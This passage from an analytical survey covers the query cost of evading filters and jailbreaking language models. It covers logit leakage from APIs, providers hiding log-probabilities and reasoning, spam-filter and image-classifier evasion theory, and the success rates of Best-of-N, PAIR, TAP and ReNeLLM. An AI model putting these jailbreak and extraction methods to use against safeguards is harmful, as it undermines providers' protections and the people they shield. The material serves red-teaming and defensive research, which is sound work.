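OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently, and their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimated width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finding the widths was cheap but took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each of the GPT-3.5 models.

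### How much of the model this is

In the LLaMA models of 2023, the last layer, W, holds about 2% of the parameters of the smallest model and 0.4% of the largest. Nearly all the rest are in g, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them, because the layers inside g don't simply multiply and add. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning W. Knowing W doesn't give an attacker the gradients that GCG needs, since those have to pass through all of g.

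Once an attacker knows which combinations of logits are possible, they can work out all the logits from a few thousand of them. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for each new full set of logits from at least 20,000 to about 800. The preparation costs several hundred dollars, but the attacker can share the result with others.

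The possible combinations also work as a fingerprint. They differ from model to model and shift after slight changes to the parameters, so users could detect an update that a provider hadn't announced. An attacker whose target changes every week could then tell when earlier findings were out of date. Finlayson and colleagues emphasise the benefit to ordinary customers, who could check which model they were paying for, and therefore suggest that providers might treat the leak as a feature.

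OpenAI and Google disagreed and changed their APIs. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting which log-probabilities users see, which ended the cheap version of the attack. That May, Hayase and colleagues still thought the slower search was possible. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding noise to the logits, limiting biased queries for each prompt, or padding the last layer with fake dimensions to make a model appear wider than it is. Some of these defences would make the API less useful to honest developers.

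### What the main APIs return in late 2026

Providers have since stopped returning probabilities for many of their strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperatures. The temperature restriction matters because Carlini and colleagues had warned that free control of the temperature might also leak logits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave out log-probabilities whenever a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so they may still return them.

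OpenAI doesn't give a reason in either document. A user on its developer forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first. They would probably be less useful to an attacker for such models anyway, because the model usually decides whether to comply during its hidden reasoning, and the probabilities that led to that decision are not those of the visible answer.

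In July 2025 Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to understand the model's choices and build more reliable applications. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model didn't support them. Another developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, still got them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked Google whether the change was a bug or intentional.

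Reasoning has become harder to see as well. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API returns only the final output unless the developer asks for a summary of the model's thoughts. Google used to show the raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers who relied on them to find errors objected when Google replaced them with summaries. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, a Google DeepMind product manager responded that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts. Google conceded in *Massive Regression*, a thread on its forum, that the summaries didn't give developers enough depth.

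Of the three, Anthropic publishes the most restrictive rules on reasoning and explains them most explicitly. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models omit it by default. Several current models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas while "preventing misuse", so an attacker may still learn from a summary why the model refused a request.

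The misuse Anthropic describes in most detail is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission. Anthropic's API returns Claude's full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that the developer can send it back with the next message and Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users had found they could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks that nothing before the reasoning has changed. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models.

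Anthropic worries that a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities without the accompanying safeguards. A jailbreaker would want the same data for a different purpose, since a model trained on the target's answers can also be a better surrogate. Restrictions on distillation may therefore hinder jailbreaks too, although Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for them.

Some API feedback has since become more detailed. For several Claude models, the API can label a refusal "reasoning_extraction", so the user knows the request was refused for seeking the model's reasoning. Since June 2026, OpenAI's API has let developers get moderation scores for the input and output along with the model's answer. These scores help developers screen what their own users write, but they are also the kind of score that Hayase and colleagues' search lowered. If a company uses OpenAI's moderation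 model as its only filter, attackers can practise against that filter from their own accounts. The scores would be a less reliable guide to any private classifiers that OpenAI runs around its models.

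## Query complexity from spam filters to language models

Query complexity is the number of queries an attacker can expect to need, which depends on the target and on what the attacker counts as success. Token probabilities make each query more useful than a bare refusal does, but they aren't enough to determine this number. An attacker may need only a few queries to get any message through, but millions to find the best message that gets through. Researchers first proved these counts for spam filters and have since looked for similar laws for language models.

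### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek set out the problem in 2005. A filter either blocks or passes each possible message. The attacker knows the filter's features but not its weights, and can send any combination of feature values to see whether the filter blocks it. They call each such test a membership query. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

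The attacker also has an ideal message x⁰, such as the most persuasive version of a sales pitch. Changing it makes it less persuasive, so every other message x has a cost:

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and cᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words.

The attacker wants a message that passes the filter at no more than k times the lowest cost of any message that passes. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable in this sense if some method always finds such a message with polynomially many queries. That is, the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages.

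Some filters don't meet this standard. Suppose a filter has 20 yes-or-no features and passes only two of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible messages. The attacker has one of the two, but the other would suit the attacker much better. Each blocked message rules out only itself, so the attacker may have to try nearly all of them. A short logical formula can describe such a filter, and every extra feature doubles the number of messages to search. Other formulas require far fewer queries. If a filter blocks only messages with one particular combination of features, the attacker can take a blocked message, flip its features one at a time and see which flips let it through, using one query per feature.

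### Filters that add up weights

Filters that add up weights are also easy to evade. Lowd and Meek proved that if the features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost with polynomially many queries, for any positive ε.

Suppose a filter has two features, with weights of 2 and 1, and blocks messages that score above a threshold of 15. The attacker's ideal message has feature values of 6 and 8, so it scores 2 × 6 + 8 = 20 and has to lose 5 points. If changes to both features count equally, the smallest change that works is lowering the first feature by 2.5. The second feature alone would have to fall by 5, and splitting the change between them would take more than 2.5 in total, because a unit of change in the second feature removes only half as many points.

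The attacker therefore needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If changing the first feature cost three times as much, lowering it by 2.5 would cost 7.5, and the second feature would be the better choice.

The attacker can't see these scores but can find the 2.5 by binary search, which halves the range of possible answers with each query. Suppose the attacker already knows that lowering the first feature by 4 works.

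| Reduction tried | Score (hidden) | Answer | Smallest reduction that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | Blocked | Between 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 14 | Passed | Between 2 and 3 |
| 2.5 | 15 | Passed | Between 2 and 2.5 |
| 2.25 | 15.5 | Blocked | Between 2.25 and 2.5 |
| 2.375 | 15.25 | Blocked | Between 2.375 and 2.5 |

After five queries, the attacker has a message that passes and knows that it costs at most about 5% more than the best one that changes only this feature. Ten more queries would narrow the range about a thousandfold. Lowd and Meek's method runs a search like this for every feature to estimate its weight, then changes the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.

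This doesn't work for words that are either present or absent, because there is nothing to halve. For these features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But an attacker who counts all changes equally can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal message. They start from the message that passes and undo every change they can without getting blocked. They also look for pairs of changes that they can replace with a single one.

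When neither step is possible any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass the filter, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The attacker could then still replace those two changes with that one.

### The test on Hotmail's messages

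Lowd and Meek tried this second method on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. Each run started from one legitimate email and one spam email.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median queries | Most queries in a run | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 English words | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | The 1,000 commonest | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
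| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 English words | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | The 1,000 commonest | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

The messages were closer to the minimum number of word changes than the theory guarantees. At least half needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker couldn't begin because swapping words between the two emails never revealed one that mattered. This happened in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of the runs against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of emails would usually solve the problem.

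Against naive Bayes, the list of common words cut the median number of queries from 261,000 to 25,000. This reduction came because the list was shorter, not because the words were common, since using 1,000 random words took slightly fewer queries. With a shorter list, the attacker had to make more changes to the message because the best words were often missing.

Knowledge of the features did help in another way, because even the random list contained only words that the filter used.

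### Evasion without learning the boundary

For numerical features, Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the weights and then uses them to evade the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade these filters, and many other classifiers, without learning the weights first. The method requires only that either the blocked inputs or the passed ones form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Filters that add up weights meet this condition, as does a detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

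Suppose the blocked messages form the convex set, and the attacker wants to know whether any message with a cost of up to C gets through. The attacker only needs to try the messages that reach cost C by raising or lowering a single feature. With D features, there are 2D such messages. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block everything between them, so the lowest cost of a message that gets through is above C. If it lets one through, the lowest cost is at most C. The attacker can then run a binary search on C.

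In the example with weights of 2 and 1, setting C to 2 gives four messages with scores of 16, 24, 18 and 22, and the filter blocks all four. With C at 3, lowering the first feature gives a score of 14 and the message passes. The attacker now knows that the lowest cost is between 2 and 3, but has learned very little about the second weight.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) puts the attacker's maximum at 2 × D × L queries, where L is the number of steps in the binary search. A refined version, which follows one feature for several steps before it checks the others, needs on the order of L + D√L. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least D queries and at least L in the worst case, so there is little room for improvement. If the passed messages form the convex set instead, their method needs far more queries,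 and the number grows roughly as D⁵.

The way the attacker measures cost can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the blocked messages form the convex set, but the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message rather than the sum of the changes. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, any method then needs, in the worst case, at least this many queries:

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

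With 100 features and a message whose cost may be up to twice the minimum (ε = 1), this is (4/3)⁴⁹, or about 1.3 million. If the cost were the sum of the changes, 800 queries would always be enough, provided the attacker knew at the start that the lowest cost was between 1 and 1,000. More computing power doesn't lower the 1.3 million, because the limit exists only because each answer gives the attacker little information.

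These results assume that the attacker knows all the features, can send any combination of feature values, and always gets the same answer to the same query. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may get noisy answers or know only some of the features. An attacker's queries also have to be actual emails, and it can be hard to write an email with given feature values.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) later proved, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, that if a defender can efficiently learn any given classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from the classifier's answers. The copy agrees with the original on nearly all inputs of the usual kind, but the attacker may need one of the exceptions. For example, a copy that blocks everything would almost perfectly match the filter that passes two messages in a million, but it wouldn't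 help find the one that better suits the attacker.

### Attacks on images that use only labels

Neural networks that classify images don't generally have convex sets on either side of the boundary, so the earlier methods don't apply to them, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack lacks the guarantees of those methods. The attacker wants an image that looks like a particular photograph but gets a wrong label, and sees only the label the target assigns to each query.

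The attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise. If the attacker wants a particular label, it starts from another photograph that has this label. It then repeats three steps:

1. Change the image slightly at random, while keeping it at the same distance from the original photograph.
2. Move it slightly closer to the original.
3. Keep the result if the label is still wrong, and otherwise try a different random change.

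On ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to make its change to the image as small as it could. A standard attack that used the network's weights needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradient calculations. DeepFool, a faster attack, needed 44 evaluations and gradient calculations in total. The changes to the image were about equally small, so an attacker could do without the weights by sending many more queries.

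An attacker who only wants a convincing image can stop much earlier. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people would see as a cat, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the random changes that it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use them. Their attack first finds a point x on the boundary by binary search between the original and an image with a wrong label. It then tries B small random changes u₁ to u_B around that point and calculates

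direction = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

The small number δ sets the size of the changes, and φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average therefore adds the changes that lead to a wrong label and subtracts the others. With enough changes, it points roughly in the direction of the gradient, which the attacker can't see. The attack takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

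The table compares the two attacks against a ResNet-50, using 100 photographs. It gives their median distances as the typical change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 58 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 54 | 25 |
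| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 7.2 |

A claim that an attack "takes 5,000 queries" means little without the size of the change to the input and the kind of error the attacker wants. With that many queries, HopSkipJump can find an almost invisible change that works if any wrong label will do, but not if the attacker needs a particular one.

Newer attacks are designed to save even more queries. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) presents a method for attackers limited to 1,000 queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares directions without searching for the exact point where each one crosses the boundary. If changing the image by a given amount fools the network in one direction but not in another, the first direction is better.

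Both attacks in the table use straight-line distance, for which Nelson and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of values being changed. A photograph of this size has 150,528 colour values, so the minimum would be astronomically large. The results don't conflict, because that minimum applies to an attacker who must get close to the best possible image whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. The image attacks don't guarantee this. When Brendel and colleagues ran theirs ten times on one photograph, each run ended in one of two quite different places.

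### What changes with a language model

Someone writing a jailbreak has much more freedom than a spammer. A spammer still has to sell something, and someone altering a photograph has to keep it looking like the original, but a jailbreak can be as long and strange as the attacker likes. Researchers therefore have no agreed cost function for jailbreaks. Lowd and Meek observed that if the cost function gives every input the same value, the attacker in their problem needs no queries, because they start with a message that the filter already lets through, and no other message would be better. A jailbreaker usually doesn't start with an input that works.

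A harmless question that the model answers can't serve as a starting point, because the answer doesn't help the attacker. A sensible cost function might measure how far the answer falls short of what the attacker wanted. But the attacker could measure this shortfall only after seeing the answer, and the tests of jailbreak judges showed that even researchers have trouble measuring it.

Language models also answer with some randomness, which makes binary search unreliable. A single misleading answer can make the attacker discard the half of the range that contains the boundary. The attacker can repeat each query, but this may take many repetitions. If a model complies with an input 60% of the time, the attacker needs about 65 answers for a 95% chance that most of them comply. A jailbreaker, however, may need only one harmful answer and can keep trying until the model gives one.

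Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who deliberately makes the answers random by choosing between two classifiers for each message. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of messages, and the defender picks the first with probability p, the attacker's best copy still gets this share wrong:

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If two filters disagree on 10% of messages and are equally likely to handle each one, the attacker's error is 5%, however many answers they collect. In experiments with email, this protection weakened when the defender had more training data, because both filters became more accurate and so more alike.

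There is also no single boundary to search for, because the language model and any safeguard classifier each have their own, and the provider may change either one between queries. Even for one fixed model, there is no point halfway between two words, and an attacker who changes a request word by word may see the model refuse, then answer, then refuse again. An attacker who knows that the model refuses two versions of a request therefore can't be sure that it refuses the versions in between, as they could if the blocked messages formed a convex set.

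### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a law that needs neither a cost function nor a boundary. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact T about the target. Each query returns a signal Z, which may contain text, logits or the model's reasoning. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much one such signal reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T on average. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit, and provides less if it is noisy or easy to predict. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, Kaneko and Baldwin claim that the number of queries N must satisfy

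N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

They tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, with a limit of 2,000 queries per attack. The attackers tried to jailbreak the models, extract system prompts and recover texts that the researchers had trained the models to forget. Some attackers used GCG or an automated jailbreaker called PAIR to adapt their inputs to earlier answers, while others only reworded the same request repeatedly.

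According to the researchers' summary, an attack took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the model's text, about 100 with logits as well, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. The researchers also estimated the information per answer, I(Z;T), for each kind of feedback. For adaptive attackers, doubling this information roughly halved the number of queries. On logarithmic scales, the slopes of queries against information ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 across the seven models, close to the −1 of exact inverse proportion. For attackers who only reworded their requests, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which makes sense because those attackers didn't use the extra information.

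Showing attackers more of a model's output reduces the number of queries they need, but the size of the reduction is less clear. Kaneko and Baldwin report in their results that revealing both logits and reasoning reduces the number roughly tenfold. But in their conclusion they write that the median for jailbreaks falls from "thousands of queries to tens", although they stopped every attack at 2,000. They judged jailbreaks with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which can flag an answer as harmful even if it is no use to the attacker.

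### Checking the bound

The claimed minimum is wrong for the simplest possible secret. Suppose T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every query reveals it without error. Each answer then provides one bit, and the attacker knows T after one query. But for ε = 1/1024, the formula gives

log₂(1024) / 1 = 10

The formula also fails when answers are noisy. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries. But an attacker who takes the majority of nine answers is wrong only 0.089% of the time, which is below 1/1024 (0.098%).

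The error comes from a step in the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information behind it. For a secret with two equally likely values, it gives

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the uncertainty that an error probability of ε allows to remain. For ε = 1/1024, 1 − h(ε) is 0.99, so one noiseless answer is enough. As ε gets smaller, 1 − h(ε) approaches 1, while log₂(1/ε) grows without limit. The proof argues that the remaining uncertainty is below log₂(1/ε), then concludes that the attacker must have gathered at least log₂(1/ε) bits. That doesn't follow.

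When answers are noisy, each additional one reduces the chance of error by a roughly constant factor, so the number needed for a very small ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε). But dividing log₂(1/ε) by the mutual information doesn't generally give the minimum number. Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of their adaptive attacks needed fewer queries than the formula predicts. That result covers only those attacks, so it can't repair the proof.

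It is also unclear what the secret is in a jailbreak. In the proof, T is a fixed fact about the target, but in the jailbreak experiments T is whether an attempt succeeded, which depends on the attacker's input. The attacker's main difficulty is finding an input that works rather than recognising that it has worked.

We can state this search as a problem with many possible answers. Let the secret be which one of K equally likely candidates works. Fano's inequality then gives a valid minimum, which Kaneko and Baldwin also derive:

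N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

If the attacker adapts to earlier answers, I must be the most information any one answer could provide, whatever the attacker has already learned. With K = 2, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no useful bound for yes-or-no secrets. With 2²⁰ candidates, one-bit answers and ε = 1/1024, it gives a minimum of 19 queries. The original formula gives a minimum of ten, which is true in this case but weaker.

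This version fits extracting a system prompt better than jailbreaking, because only one of many possible prompts is right. Even for extraction, it assumes that all prompts are equally likely, whereas an attacker can usually guess that a system prompt is in ordinary language.

### Guessing and halving

Blind guessing is a useful baseline for these query counts. If one rewording in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, an attacker who tries rewordings at random needs 1,000 queries on average. Kaneko and Baldwin's figure for attackers who saw only text was about the same, so that figure alone doesn't show that those attackers learned anything from the text.

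When successes are rarer, good feedback can save far more queries. Suppose exactly one of 2²⁰ candidates works, and the target reveals only whether each guess is correct. The attacker may need about a million tries, and half a million on average. The first answer is almost certain to be no, so it provides only about 0.00002 bits of information.

Suppose instead that each answer tells the attacker which half of the remaining candidates contains the right one. These answers also have only two possible values, but each provides a full bit of information. One query leaves 524,288 candidates, ten leave 1,024, and twenty leave one.

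## Query counts of automated jailbreakers

Programs that search for jailbreaks do better than blind guessing, but they can't rule out half the remaining possibilities with each answer. They have two basic designs. In repeated sampling, the program sends random variations of a request until one works, and a failed try has no effect on the next. In a refinement loop, a second language model, the proposer, reads the target's answer and writes a new input. Both designs need only black-box access and the text of the answers, so access can't explain any difference in their query counts.

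### Repeated sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest example of the first design. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random surface changes to harmful requests and sent up to N readable versions of each one to the target. A language model judged every answer, and the search stopped at the first harmful one. The attacker doesn't need the target's output probabilities or a separate model to propose prompts.

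A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. The researchers read all the answers that the judge flagged and counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if the information was incomplete.

With 500 tries on each of three leading models of the time, Best-of-N's random changes worked between 3.5 and 22 times as well as repeating the plain request. But when Hughes and colleagues sent the successful inputs again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time on average, so a success in this kind of search often means that an unlikely answer finally came up.

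### A law for the number of tries

The success rate rose with N in a regular way, which the researchers described with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The numbers a and b depend on the target. When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is close to the share that still fail, so the law describes how slowly that share shrinks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two results above give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The resulting curve gives a success rate of 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000, so each tenfold increase in tries helps less than the one before. Predictions of the success rates at 10,000 tries, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

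The slow curve can come from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. For a single request with a fixed chance of success, the chance that every try fails falls much faster. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. After 50 tries, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded but only 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 52%. After 1,000 tries, the average is 82%. If every request instead had a 5.05% chance per try, the average of the two rates, 92% would have succeeded after 50 tries.

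The power law therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as the target, and it may not hold far beyond the data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that Best-of-N doesn't follow a clean power law. It attributes the faster rise others reported at large N to the limited size of their datasets.

Counting tries also makes sense only if the tries differ. If a target always gives the same answer to the same input, a hundred identical queries reveal no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking how many distinct answers the N tries produced. It also converts stored results into an expected query count. If k of the M stored answers to a request are harmful, an attacker who draws them in random order will reach the first harmful one, on average, at draw (M + 1)/(k + 1). With 4 harmful answers among 100, this is about 20.

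### Refinement loops

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known refinement loop, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). The proposer writes an input, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the attack fails, the proposer revises the input based on the answer and the score.

In 2023, "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" reported that PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG, the white-box suffix search. The PAIR figure is an average over successful attacks only, so it leaves out the queries spent on requests that never succeeded. Each request had a limit of 90 queries, and the last column below adds the missing queries by assuming that every failure used all 90.

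| Target | Success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |

The reported query count makes Claude Instant look easier to attack than GPT-4, because the three requests that worked on it happened to take few queries. Chao and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "a few dozen queries" on their project page.

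*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR to a tree search called TAP. At each step, the proposer writes several versions of the prompt, and another model discards those that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. The search continues from the versions whose answers scored best. In the paper's tests, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 39.6.

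Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. When the proposer wrote only one version at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times. When TAP did not discard bad inputs early, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. Early discarding reduces queries to the target but requires more work on the attacker's side.

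### What counts as a query

Papers have since given several query counts for PAIR. Its inventors report 23.7 queries for GPT-4, counting only successes. Mehrotra and colleagues report 39.6, which must include failures, because their table also gives PAIR an average of 60 queries against Llama 2, where it never succeeded. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.3 across a newer set of targets, but that figure includes calls to the proposer. The requests and judges differ too, so the three numbers don't show whether PAIR has become more or less efficient.

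Kulshreshtha and colleagues' own method averages 7.9 calls per success. This count includes calls to a model that repairs badly formatted answers but excludes calls to the judges, and the attacker reuses one opening exchange for every request to the same target. Each choice is defensible, but estimating how many suspicious messages a provider would receive requires a different count from estimating the attacker's bill.

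### Eleven attacks on equal budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 attacks under the same rules. Every answer the target generates counts as a query, including refusals and answers used only for warm-up. Calls to the attacker's own model are counted separately. The search stops at the first success, and a failed search uses the whole budget.

Which attack looks better can depend on the query budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 queries, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 queries. The same reversal appears in the averages over five targets: two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o, with 100 requests for each.

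| Queries allowed | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 54.4% | 78.6% | 99.4% |

ReNeLLM, which has a model rewrite the request and place it inside another task, needed by far the fewest target queries but many attacker calls. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed a budget of one target query and an average of 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target queries and an average of 7.1 attacker calls. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls. A fixed set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on 91% of requests on average, without a proposer and using feedback only to know when to stop.

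The averages hide large differences between targets. On a second set of 200 requests, TAP beat Best-of-N on GPT-4o by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 queries, while Best-of-N won on the larger gpt-oss model by 71.0% to 22.5%. A different choice of five targets could easily have changed the overall ranking. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals hindered one of the other methods that learn from answers. They may have hindered TAP too, since identical refusals give the proposer no information for improving its next prompt.

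PAIR's results may understate what it can do. According to the settings, it ran as a single chain of up to 100 revisions, whereas its inventors recommended many short chains and saw performance fall in chains longer than 50. The proposer was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and replacing it with another model of the same size raised PAIR's average from 54.4% to 62.6%. The judge was a safeguard classifier, which can flag an answer that is of little use to the attacker. The researchers estimated how much the results depend on the choice of requests, but not how much they would vary with a rerun of the attacks or a different judge.

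A further test covered GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 20 queries and a stricter judge. All three models have since had successors, but they were much newer than the other targets. TAP, which uses a proposer, had an average success rate of 35.0%, compared with 7.0% for Best-of-N, which makes random surface changes.

### Why tens of queries can be enough

Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries partly because the spammer wanted a message as close as possible to the ideal spam, while a jailbreaker can stop at the first harmful answer.

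Best-of-N shows how much this easier goal can explain. It has no proposer and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, yet it succeeded on an average of 27.2% of requests within five queries. It still relies on its designers' knowledge, because they chose kinds of changes that leave a request readable to a language model. The handwritten templates rely even more on their writers' knowledge.

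A proposer supplies such knowledge automatically. It has learned from vast amounts of text how people phrase, justify and disguise requests, and its training data may also include chatbots' responses to them. This improves the attacker's odds before the first query. If one in 20 of the proposer's suggestions works, compared with one in 1,000 random variations, the attacker needs 20 tries on average instead of 1,000. Achieving the same 50-fold improvement by querying the target would take about 5.6 perfect yes-or-no answers, each halving the number of candidates (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6).

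If this is the main explanation, a proposer should do well even without learning from its failures. In the test on the three newer models, He and colleagues' own method succeeded on 70.3% of requests within 20 queries, although its proposer rewrites the request each time without seeing earlier answers. Chao and colleagues had also found that successes were most likely on the first or second query of a chain.

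PAIR's results on equal budgets suggest the opposite. It succeeded on 0.8% of requests with one query, a lower rate than Best-of-N's, and on 29.8% with five. Five independent tries of the same quality could have reached 4% at most. The small proposer made poor first guesses and then improved, so the feedback probably helped, although asking for a different version might explain some of the improvement. The value of feedback seems to depend on how good the proposer's first guesses are.

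Attackers can also use what they learn from one request on the next. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) gave a simple learning algorithm 70 known jailbreaks and about 9,000 practice requests. The algorithm tries a jailbreak on each request and becomes more likely to choose it again if it works. After practice, it chose one jailbreak for each of 1,239 new requests and succeeded on up to 97% of them, averaged over 15 open-weight models. The search uses no proposer. The final phase takes one query per request, but the practice adds about seven more if its queries are spread over the new requests.

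### More capable attackers

A more capable proposer should need fewer queries, or succeed more often with the same number. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the second prediction on more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with at most 25 tries per request. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse the task. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

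An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the median curve is

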